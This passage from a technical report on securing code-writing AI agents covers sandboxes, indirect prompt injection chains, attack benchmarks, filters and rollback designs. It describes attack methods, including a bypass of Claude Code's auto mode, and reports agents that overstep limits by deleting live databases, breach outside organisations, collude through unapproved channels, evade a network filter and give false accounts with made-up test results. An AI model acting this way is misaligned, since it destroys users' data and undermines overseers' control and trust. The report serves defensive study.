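A sandbox takes work to set up. Claude Code's sandbox needs two extra packages on Linux, and recent versions of Ubuntu may need a change to a security profile. It doesn't run directly on Windows, but it works in WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. Some programs won't run in the sandbox, and others need access to folders outside the project. Anthropic recommends allowing those folders individually instead of exempting the whole program from the sandbox.

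Blocked packages are a particular problem for an agent meant to find its own tools. Installing common packages in advance covers only the needs the operator foresaw. Otherwise, the operator has to allow access to a package site and accept the software it hosts.

Zhang and colleagues warn that people may respond to these burdens by turning the protection off. Saltzer and Schroeder made ease of use one of their eight principles so that people would routinely apply protection correctly.

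Besides the 37 coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro tested Portico on real projects with several models. Portico succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while the version that never withdrew permissions succeeded in all 42. Some contracts withdrew access too early or provided no way to renew it, and some models did not ask for access again. Better contracts might prevent some of these failures.

He did not measure how long the contracts take to write and review, or whether two people would write the same one. He found that eight templates could reproduce 35 of 36 contract structures that he had held back for testing. Routine tasks could therefore probably share most of their rules, but an agent that accepts any task would often need a contract that no template covers.

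## Instructions hidden in web pages, files and error messages

A sandbox has to let some traffic through, or the agent could do little useful work. Open access inside a sandbox is therefore safe only if the permitted traffic cannot do serious harm. An attacker can use that traffic to do serious harm without breaking the sandbox, because the model that writes the agent's programs also reads text from outside.

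In a prompt injection, someone places text in material that a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). Researchers call the injection indirect if the text arrives in a web page, an email or a file. The user is then the victim and may never see the text.

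### From a web page to a running program

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to compare the prices of office chairs. One shop's page includes a customer review that an attacker wrote for AI agents to find. The attack works like this:

1. The agent's code downloads the page and prints its text.
2. The surrounding software adds the printed text to the transcript as an observation.
3. The model reads the transcript and takes the review for part of its task.
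4. The model writes a code action that does what the attacker wanted, and the kernel runs it.

The model can make this mistake because it receives the task, its own earlier code and the review as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark which parts came from the user and train the model to give those parts more weight. But as Willison explains, models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

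An open design doesn't check the code after the model writes it, so the program runs with all the analyst's permissions. The agent is then a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare.

An agent with a fixed menu of functions can suffer the same attack, but the attacker can use only those functions, which may be enough to do harm. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an email assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. When an agent uses code actions, the attacker can get it to do anything a Python program could do with the agent's permissions.

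Code actions have one modest advantage here. A program can store the shop's page in a variable, extract the price and print only the number, so the review never reaches the model. But the model has to know how the page is laid out, and an agent on an unfamiliar site will usually print the text first.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three conditions that lets an attacker steal data through an agent:

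- the agent has access to private data;
- it reads text or images that an attacker could control;
- it can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data out.

He was warning people who might bring the three conditions together by accident when they combine ready-made tools from different makers. In an open design like DynaSaur's, a single kernel can meet all three from the start, because it can read the user's files, open any web page and connect to any server.

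A program can send data out just by fetching a page, because it has to send the server an address, and the address can contain data. This is easy to overlook because fetching a page seems like reading. The restricted version of DynaSaur could read files and visit any address, so on a machine with private files it would have met all three conditions too.

Removing any one condition prevents this kind of theft, though other harm remains possible.

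| Control | Condition it removes | What an attacker may still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Keep private files and passwords out of the sandbox | Private data | False answers, or attacks on other machines |
| Give the agent text only from trusted people | Untrusted text | Little, unless the attacker gets into a trusted source |
| Block all outbound traffic | A way out | Deleted files, or harmful files among the results |
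| Allow only listed sites | Part of the way out | Theft through a listed service |
| Keep passwords in a proxy | Part of the private data | Use of a password that the code cannot copy |
| Limit where the code can write | None | Theft, but less destruction |

Willison reports that companies have usually fixed such flaws in their products by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. According to NVIDIA, network limits also block remote shells, live connections that let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

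The trifecta covers only data theft, so an agent that lacks one of its conditions can still do damage. For example, an agent with write access could follow a hidden instruction to delete last year's invoices even if it can't send data out.

### Error messages that an outsider wrote

When the sales program failed on an amount with a comma, Python's error message ended with `'1,200.50'`. This text came from the file, so whoever wrote the file chose that part of the message. The owner of a web server can choose the entire text of an error reply. In both cases the software passes the text to the model as an observation, and the model usually acts on it next. Acting on error messages helps the model repair code, but an attacker can exploit this behavior.

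Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested this with false error messages on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source systems in which several agents divide up a task. When one agent opened the attacker's page or file, it passed on the false error as though it were genuine. If the attack worked, the system tried to run a program that would have given the attacker control of the machine. The researchers' software recorded each attempt and blocked it.

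The test covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, with three styles of error and two wordings of the user's request. Attacks through malicious web pages succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the system and how it coordinated its agents. (How these averages were calculated is somewhat unclear, because the plain means of the rates for each model would be 49% to 77%.) Older injection methods succeeded at most 1% of the time. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user asked for it outright, but it did so in 58% to 90% of the runs with malicious web pages.

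MetaGPT is the closest of the three to the design this report covers, because the tested version runs its code in a Jupyter notebook. The web attack worked on it in 90% of runs with GPT-4o and 88% with GPT-4o mini, but in 14% and 2% with the Gemini models. A malicious file already on the machine worked in 3% of runs, averaged over the models.

DynaSaur used the same two OpenAI models and took most of its tools from AutoGen. But it has only one agent, so no second agent can vouch for a false report, and the rates may not apply to it. Newer models may also resist these particular messages better.

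A container would not have protected the data inside it. A separate test on Crew AI used the attack to try to send out personal information that the agents could look up. With GPT-4o in every role, the attack succeeded in 27% of runs that started from a web page and 37% of those that started from a file. The agents could also find an attack without anyone pointing them to it. In one AutoGen run, the user asked only for a description of a harmless file, but the system explored the folder, found a malicious file and executed it.

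Genuine errors can also put secrets into the transcript. Some web services accept an access token as part of the address. If such a service refuses a request, the error from Python's `requests` package includes the full address, including the token. As with a printed environment variable, the token then reaches the company that runs the model and may end up in a log. A later injection could get the model to copy the token from the transcript, even if the code could no longer read it anywhere else.

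The surrounding software can search each observation for known passwords and remove them before the model reads it. It can also separate Python's own part of an error, such as `ValueError`, from the text that came from a file or server. This helps only if the model treats the two parts differently. Removing too much text makes the error harder to fix.

### Functions that carry an attack into later tasks

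An injection's effects often end with the task, because the next task starts with a new transcript, but they can last longer if the agent has saved something. Park describes how a single injection could start a background program in the sandbox of ChatGPT's data-analysis service that would replace the links in every document the user uploaded with links to malicious sites. Resetting the sandbox would stop the program, but a session could last for hours, and the user might send the altered documents to other people before it ended.

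DynaSaur's library could carry an attack into later tasks. Suppose an injection leads the model to write a function that extracts text from PDF files, as described, but also sends each file to the attacker. The software saves the function. In a later task, the agent searches for a way to read a PDF, finds the function and calls it. That task may involve no hostile text, and its files may be much more sensitive.

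This is an inference from how the library works, not an experimental result. But similar attacks exist. Zhang and colleagues describe memory poisoning, in which an attacker's queries lead the agent to associate another user's future request with a harmful action. NVIDIA warns about scripts in an agent's saved "skills", which run as soon as the agent uses the skill, and about project files that shape an agent's behaviour. A malicious configuration file in a shared project can affect everyone who copies the project.

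The attack would have been harder against DynaSaur because the agent seldom reused its functions and the team froze the library before the main test. An operator who wants the library to keep growing could have a person read each function before the software saves it. It would take less work to save functions only from tasks in which the agent read nothing from outside.

### Attack rates on recent models

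Dziemian and colleagues report a competition that Gray Swan, a security company, ran with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models across 41 scenarios, 15 of which involved coding agents. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

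Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. Participants also chose which scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people produced many of the successes.

Anthropic published figures for newer models in July 2026, in the system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 5. The tests used 1,130 attacks from a follow-up to the competition, chosen because they tended to work on several models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within fifteen attempts.

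| Model | Success within fifteen attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic is comparing its own models with its competitors', but it tested its own without added safeguards, while the others may have had some.

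In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios, which is the more important result if an attacker can keep trying.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections in the company's own test. At that rate, about one attack in 35 would have got through.

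Other tests give much higher rates. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average when a language model judged the results, and in 15.4% when fixed rules did. GPT-5 was vulnerable to 26.3% of the attacks, compared with 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, so a more capable model is not always safer. The security company PromptArmor claims that attacks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark succeeded against leading models from every provider.

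An attack's success also depends heavily on how it reaches the agent. In *LivePI* (2026), attacks through a group chat worked on every model tested, while attacks by email worked 2% to 20% of the time. Attacks hidden in text on Gist, a code-sharing site, failed against four models and worked 20% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's overall score is therefore a poor measure of the risk in a particular set-up.

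### How small risks add up

Even a low rate of successful injections can matter for an agent that reads many pages. If each page has an independent chance *p* of causing a successful injection, the chance of at least one in *n* pages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, this is about 10% for 100 pages and 63% for 1,000. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true value of *p* for ordinary browsing.

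*p* is the share of pages that contain an attack multiplied by the share of attacks that work. If one page in a thousand contained an attack and 2% of attacks worked, *p* would be 0.002%, and the risk over 1,000 pages would be about 2%. Choosing sources well can therefore reduce the risk as much as using a better model.

Repeated attacks on the same model succeed more often as attempts add up, but the success rate grows more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With independent attempts, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The difference is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others stay secure however often the attacker tries.

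An attacker can also use one text against many agents. A success rate of 0.2% would look reassuring to any single user, but if agents read the page a million times, the attack would succeed about 2,000 times.

### Training models to resist

Developers train their models to ignore injected instructions. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, a model that learns to attack other models while they learn to resist it. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds, and the defending models earn one for resisting and still completing their tasks. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios it tried against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, which learned from GPT-Red's attacks, fails on 0.05% of its direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

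The 0.05% failure rate applies to attacks from the model OpenAI used in training. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 60 times as often in Anthropic's test, which used attacks from other sources, hidden in material the agent was reading. The two tests differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a model can become very good at resisting one attacker and remain weaker against others.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more prompt injection attacks left them easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain many copies of the same attack. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

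### Filters and automatic approval

A filter is a separate program that looks for attacks, so it can catch some that the model misses. Anthropic uses one kind to inspect incoming text for injected instructions and another to block dangerous actions before they run. In Anthropic's browser tests on Claude Opus 4.5, improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. In the coding test on Opus 5, filtering the incoming text reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 13 to 4.

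Claude Code's "auto mode" combines both kinds of filter and replaces most requests for the user's approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure, including a study with 1,053 paid testers. Manual review is a modest standard if, as NVIDIA warns, people stop reading the requests.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. Willison writes that he would love to believe the problem is solved. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, and repeated runs of the same scenarios provide less evidence than independent attempts.

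A bigger weakness of such tests is that the attacks don't adapt to the defence. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that security researcher Johann Rehberger designed an attack for auto mode that succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. His website answered the agent's first request with an error, without instructing it to do anything harmful. The agent tried to work around the error and eventually ran a harmless script of its own, which loaded harmful code that Rehberger had supplied. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) adds that in a few cases auto mode stopped the agent from shutting down the harmful code.

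Every step in this attack looked reasonable, which makes it hard for a filter that looks for suspicious text or actions to catch. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience with a best-effort filter, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and control of outbound traffic.

Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily get past earlier defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero. Willison argues that catching 95% of attacks, as some products claim to do, is a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

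### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach is to assume that some injections will fool the model and limit what they can do. AgentSandbox, the design by Zhang and colleagues with a permanent agent and a temporary one for each task, gives the temporary agent little private data to reveal. It also uses a filter to convert replies from outside services into a fixed format before the agent reads them. For example, a flight search should return times and prices, so the format has no field for a note that demands a payment.

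The team tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work. All the agents used GPT-4o. The averages below weight the four areas equally, and two of these averages are calculated from the team's results for each area.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.81% | 44.35% |
| Markers around the user's request | 75.75% | 27.97% |
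| Repeating the request after every tool call | 85.75% | 27.33% |
| Only the tools the task needs | 71.24% | 8.90% |
| A detector that stops the agent | 36.58% | 6.79% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.00% | 4.34% |

(Zhang and colleagues give 58.84% as the attack success rate without a defence. That number is the average share of tasks completed under attack, so it seems to come from the wrong column.)

The detector stopped most attacks, but it was so sensitive that it also stopped the agent from completing more than half of the tasks it could otherwise do. AgentSandbox blocked more attacks and barely affected ordinary work. However, the team used a single fixed type of attack, and Rehberger's work gives reason to doubt that kind of test. The fixed format would also work badly for an agent like DynaSaur, because nobody can define in advance what an unfamiliar web page should contain.

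CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, separates planning from untrusted data. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads emails, pages and files, but it cannot call tools and can only return values to the program. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a set of rules before any action with outside effects.

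Suppose the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in a document. The program's steps are already set, so hidden text in the document cannot add one, such as deleting the report. But the text could still supply an attacker's address. The interpreter therefore has to track that the address came from an untrusted document and apply a rule about who may receive the report.

Such a guarantee doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, which is a major advantage over training and filters. But it requires the planning model to write the program before anyone has read the data. DynaSaur solved the coloured-cell puzzle by trying one reader, hitting a problem and writing different code. A planner that must not see untrusted text can't freely revise its code this way or safely read the full text of an error message. Willison considers CaMeL promising for developers, but points out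 that it doesn't help people who combine tools themselves.

An operator can apply a rougher version of the idea to code actions by using two kernels with separate transcripts. One has web access but no private data, and returns only values that ordinary software can check, such as a date and an exchange rate. The other has the sales records but no network. In the sales example, this would supply the exchange rate that the closed container lacked, although a malicious page could still provide a wrong but plausible rate. The method doesn't work if the search depends on private data, as when the agent has to send a customer's name to a search engine to find their new address.

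## Harm from mistaken or overreaching code without an attacker

An agent with access to files and network connections can also cause serious harm when nothing it reads is malicious. An analyst may make a harmless request that involves files and web pages with no hidden instructions, and the model may still write a program that deletes last year's records. Training against prompt injection and filtering for attacks don't help in this case.

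### Mistakes and overreach

In a mistake, the code does something the model did not intend. In overreach, the code does what the model intended, but nobody authorised it. (A model's intention here means only the plan that its reasoning and code express.)

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" means letting an agent act without asking for approval.) In one report, an agent trying to delete a file named `~` mistakenly deleted the user's home folder, which is what an unquoted `~` stands for on the command line. Another agent overreached by deleting all of a project's code after the user told it to delete only the files it had created.

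Some cases are hard to classify. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are obvious rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four coding agents tested deleted it.

The model's command deleted that file as planned, but the plan presumably did not include destroying the only copy of the passwords. A request to tidy up could also reasonably cover a file with "old" in its name. Qu and colleagues count the deletion as overreach because a careful agent would have removed the rubbish and asked about the rest. A user could just as well call it a mistake about what the file contained.

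The distinction between mistakes and overreach matters mainly when choosing a remedy. Testing a command on a copy can reveal a mistake, because the result differs from the plan. With overreach, the result matches the plan, so someone has to limit what the agent may do or have it ask first.

In 130 of the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found that the model had chosen a wrong action. It pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports, for example by deleting files it was supposed to archive. It went beyond the task in 50 and misused a tool in 27, and some reports involved more than one of these errors. Injected instructions played a part in only 21. Plenty of harm therefore occurs without an attacker, but the reports can't be used to estimate how often agents go wrong, because people tend to report dramatic or surprising failures.

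### How often agents exceed their instructions

Qu and colleagues measured overreach in about 7,500 runs of four coding agents on 500 harmless tasks, with permission requests turned off. Their software recorded each agent's commands and compared the files before and after each run. They counted a run as overreach if the agent did something outside the authorised scope that either changed the system or read from a sensitive place, such as a folder of SSH keys.

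Each agent ran with several models. Three models ran in all four agents:

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The software around the model made more difference than the model itself. Sonnet 4.6 overreached 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which is designed to stop and ask whether to continue. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, so stopping to ask did not obviously reduce task completion, although its figures exclude runs that timed out.

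The true rates for the other three agents are probably somewhat lower than those in the table. A person checked 50 of the runs and found that the automatic rules had caught every case of overreach, but only 76% of the runs they flagged really involved it. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, which was also among the most frequently flagged.

Qu and colleagues also wrote two prompts for each of 76 tasks, identical except that only one included a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch. In Claude Code, removing the statement raised the rate of overreach from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. Rashidi quotes the GLM-4.6 result as a finding about Claude Code, without mentioning that the model came from another company. In the larger set of tasks, where other features also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6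 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

Stating the limits of a task is therefore easy and probably worthwhile, but it doesn't enforce them. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of these, the surrounding software had dropped the instruction when shortening a long transcript, so a model better at following instructions would not have helped.

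### Deleted data

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, an online programming service, destroyed more than 1,200 records while deploying software. During a migration in 2026, a Cursor agent running on a Claude model erased the live database of a company called PocketOS without asking anyone to confirm. The backup was on the same storage volume, so the agent erased that too. Jer Crane, who reported the loss, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

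Qu and colleagues cite both cases as examples of overreach, though their brief summaries don't rule out a mistake. Whether the agent overreached or made a mistake, PocketOS would have kept its data if the backup had been somewhere the agent could not reach.

In one case collected by Zhong and colleagues, a Cursor user turned off the protection against deleting files so that the agent could remove some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

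Zhong and colleagues studied the consequences in the 207 reports that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting files was the most common operation (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaking secrets (17%). In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder. Among cases where the report showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair.

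In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account of events, such as made-up test results.

### What agents refuse and what they run

An agent might still prevent harm by refusing to run dangerous code. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,050 cases covering 25 kinds of risk. It gave 19 agents, including some built on CodeAct, a risky program or a description of one to run in a container. A script then checked the result, for example whether a system file still existed.

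The agents more often refused to delete system files or change startup settings than to run subtly faulty code, such as encryption that used predictable random numbers. They were also more likely to comply when the request was in ordinary language. The models are from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are out of date.

The difference is less worrying than it sounds, because deleting a system file does damage at once, while faulty encryption usually does none until someone relies on it, and a programmer may have a good reason to run faulty code. But subtle faults are easy to miss, and agents also write them. On SecureVibeBench, a benchmark Rashidi describes, the best agent tested produced code that was both correct and secure in only 23.8% of cases.

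Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, tested newer agents on RedCode's cases. They first asked for each risky operation directly. They then presented the same operation as part of routine software work, and revised the request if the agent refused or failed. They judged the outcome by what the agent did in the container, regardless of its reply.

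| Agent and type of request | Refused when asked directly | Carried out when asked directly | Carried out when disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, given code | 28.3% | 69.8% | 92.5% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, given a description | 33.7% | 61.4% | 86.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.1, given code | 17.2% | 79.7% | 96.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.1, given a description | 13.7% | 80.4% | 100.0% |

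Claude Code's percentages for code would fit a sample of only 53 cases, so small differences mean little.

In Ge and colleagues' tests of the 12 other combinations of agent and model, the agents carried out direct requests at average rates of 44.36% for code and 28.02% for descriptions. The paper reports these figures as refusal rates, but the refusal rates in its own results average about 34% for code and 52% for descriptions. After the requests were disguised, the agents carried out about 74% of them for code and 53% for descriptions.

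Ge and colleagues measured agents refusing a request in one form and carrying it out in another. They call this a gap between language and execution, a term that could wrongly suggest that an agent says no and then acts anyway. Someone who disguises a harmful request is behaving like an attacker, so the last column provides little evidence about honest users.

Both commercial agents carried out most of the risky operations when asked directly, so a user who asks for something harmful by mistake can't count on the agent to object.

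### Tests that reached outside systems

In 2026, agents that developers were testing for hacking skills also acted on the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. Attacking a system was often the task, but the agents overreached by choosing real targets that nobody had authorised.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations going back to April. A malicious Python package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The evaluations were misconfigured, which suggests that the models were not meant to have access to real organisations. In August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

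OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They had exchanged messages and files through an unapproved channel. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. If so, trying to do well on the test was enough to lead the agents to attack another company. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks.

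The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%).

In another OpenAI incident, on September 20, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and paused all other work in which its most capable models use tools.

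These incidents involved unusually capable models, often instructed to attack something, so they are weak evidence of how often an office agent would do the same. But they show that a test environment thought to be closed can be open, and that its operator may find out only after an outsider has been harmed.

### Asking a person first

Having a person approve each action can work as a safeguard when the requests are rare and clear. But a long session can produce hundreds of them, and people get used to clicking yes. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

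Another 31 reports involved approval requests that didn't show the user what would happen. In one, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval request showed a dense shell script and included an option to stop being asked about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the user can change. Even a short request can be uninformative, because approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever the script contains.

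Code actions make approval even harder, because a reviewer may have to read a new program at every step and remember what earlier steps left in the Python kernel.

Approving the effects of the code would be easier than approving the code itself. A request to send five invoices totalling €4,200 to five named customers takes seconds to check, and a duplicate would stand out. The software can summarise the effects this way if the invoices pass through a dedicated invoicing tool, but it can't generally work out in advance what an unfamiliar Python program will do.

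OpenHands' low rates of overreach suggest that stopping to ask a person can be useful, though Qu and colleagues did not test how well people answer. Rashidi cites a review that found academic papers rarely study the approval and permission systems companies use.

### Rules that check code before it runs

Software can also check every action against rules, which spares the user most of the requests. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. An operator could write this one for the agent that sends invoices:

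```
rule @confirm_invoices
trigger PythonREPL
check sends_invoice
enforce user_inspection
end
```

An AgentSpec rule can be triggered whenever the agent tries to run Python code. The operator has to write both the rule and any function it uses, such as `sends_invoice`, which examines the code and returns true if it would send an invoice. If it returns true, AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks the user. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a different action or tell the model to reconsider.

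Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on a CodeAct agent with 750 RedCode cases. They report that it stopped unsafe code in more than 90% of cases. In their detailed results, the agent tried to run 422 programs and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 (79%). The rate rises to 91% without two types of case in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the intended fault. The researchers then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

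The team wrote these rules by hand from RedCode's own descriptions of the risks. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87.26% of risky programs, but they covered the same 25 kinds of risk. Both results therefore measure how well AgentSpec catches dangers that someone has already described, not how it would handle new ones.

AgentSpec's rules also share the weakness of any filter that reads code. One suggested check for deletion looks for a command such as `rm`, which a program can easily avoid using. The rules are more reliable when there is only one way to perform an action. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can transfer money only through a dedicated tool, and a rule asks the user to confirm any transfer to someone outside the family. Transfers would be easy to detect in this case, but only because the agent has to use a ready-made tool.

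Overreach is also hard to prevent with rules, because a rule has to define in advance what is forbidden, and deleting a file may be right for one task but wrong for another. Rashidi notes that none of the access-control papers in his review covers harmless but unrequested actions.

### Undoing changes to files

If nobody can reliably judge a program beforehand, the system can let it run and keep its changes provisional. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that does this. When an agent opens a file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and applies the changes there. The agent sees the new version, but the original stays unchanged. Deletions and renames are provisional too. At the end, the user reviews a list of all the changes and accepts or rejects them, which the agent cannot do.

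YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command by default. The agent can see which files the command changed, including any the command didn't report, and return to an earlier snapshot if something is wrong.

Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the agents left them for the user to judge. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed less input from the user with it. These results are good, but the test of harmful side effects covered only 11 tasks.

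The three missed cases resemble `.env.old`, because an agent can't learn from a snapshot whether the user wanted a file deleted. The final review can catch such errors if the user reads the list carefully. One list of changed files is easier to check than hundreds of commands, but if the list is long, users could fall into the same habit of clicking yes.

Ordinary version control offers less protection. Git tracks only selected files within a project, and often excludes the ones that hold passwords. It usually stores its history in a folder inside the project, where the agent can delete it.

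Restoring a file does not restore the memory of an IPython kernel. If the agent restores yesterday's version of a table, the kernel may still hold today's version in memory, and the next code action could write it back. The operator would have to restore the kernel to the same point or restart it. Some sandboxes can restore more than files. Rashidi describes one that groups an agent's actions into units and can reverse each unit as a whole. Its developers report that every rollback succeeded in their own tests.

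### Effects on other people's systems

A snapshot can restore only what it contains. A sandbox holds only a small part of what an agent's actions can affect, so resetting it does not undo changes the agent made elsewhere.

If an agent emails a price list to the wrong customer, resetting the agent's environment may delete its copy of the email but not the customer's. If the agent deletes records from an online service, only that service can restore them. The package from Anthropic's tests had already run on 15 systems, and rebuilding the test environment would not have removed it from any of them. A reset may also erase the agent's only record of what it did.

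A second action can reverse some outside effects. For example, a company can refund a payment, withdraw a package or replace a stolen password. But these remedies take time, often require another party's help, and can't change what happened in the meantime. Replacing a stolen password prevents further use of it but doesn't recover data that someone has already copied.

For this reason, YoloFS by default asks before the agent reads from the user's home folder, which may hold secrets, but lets the agent change files freely because the user can still reject the changes. An operator could apply the same principle to the network by holding the agent's emails, payments and deletions until someone approves them as a batch. YoloFS doesn't do this, because it controls only files. Holding these actions would rule out tasks in which the agent needs an answer from the outside service before it can continue.

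### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that nobody should build agents like DynaSaur at all. They define fully autonomous agents as "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". They work at Hugging Face, which also develops smolagents. Their argument has four main premises:

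1. The more an agent decides for itself, the less control people have over it.
2. Risks to people increase as they give up control.
3. An agent that can create and run new code can get around the limits its developers set.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify these risks, while agents under partial human control offer a better balance.

Mitchell and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth level, the model chooses which functions to use and when, but people decide which functions exist. At the fifth level, the model writes and runs new code, and the system is in control.

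This scale leaves out how much the code can reach. An agent that writes Python in a closed container with one spreadsheet is at the fifth level, yet it can do less harm than a fourth-level agent with a ready-made function for transferring money. The agent in the container also may not meet their definition, since it operates within constraints that someone set in advance.

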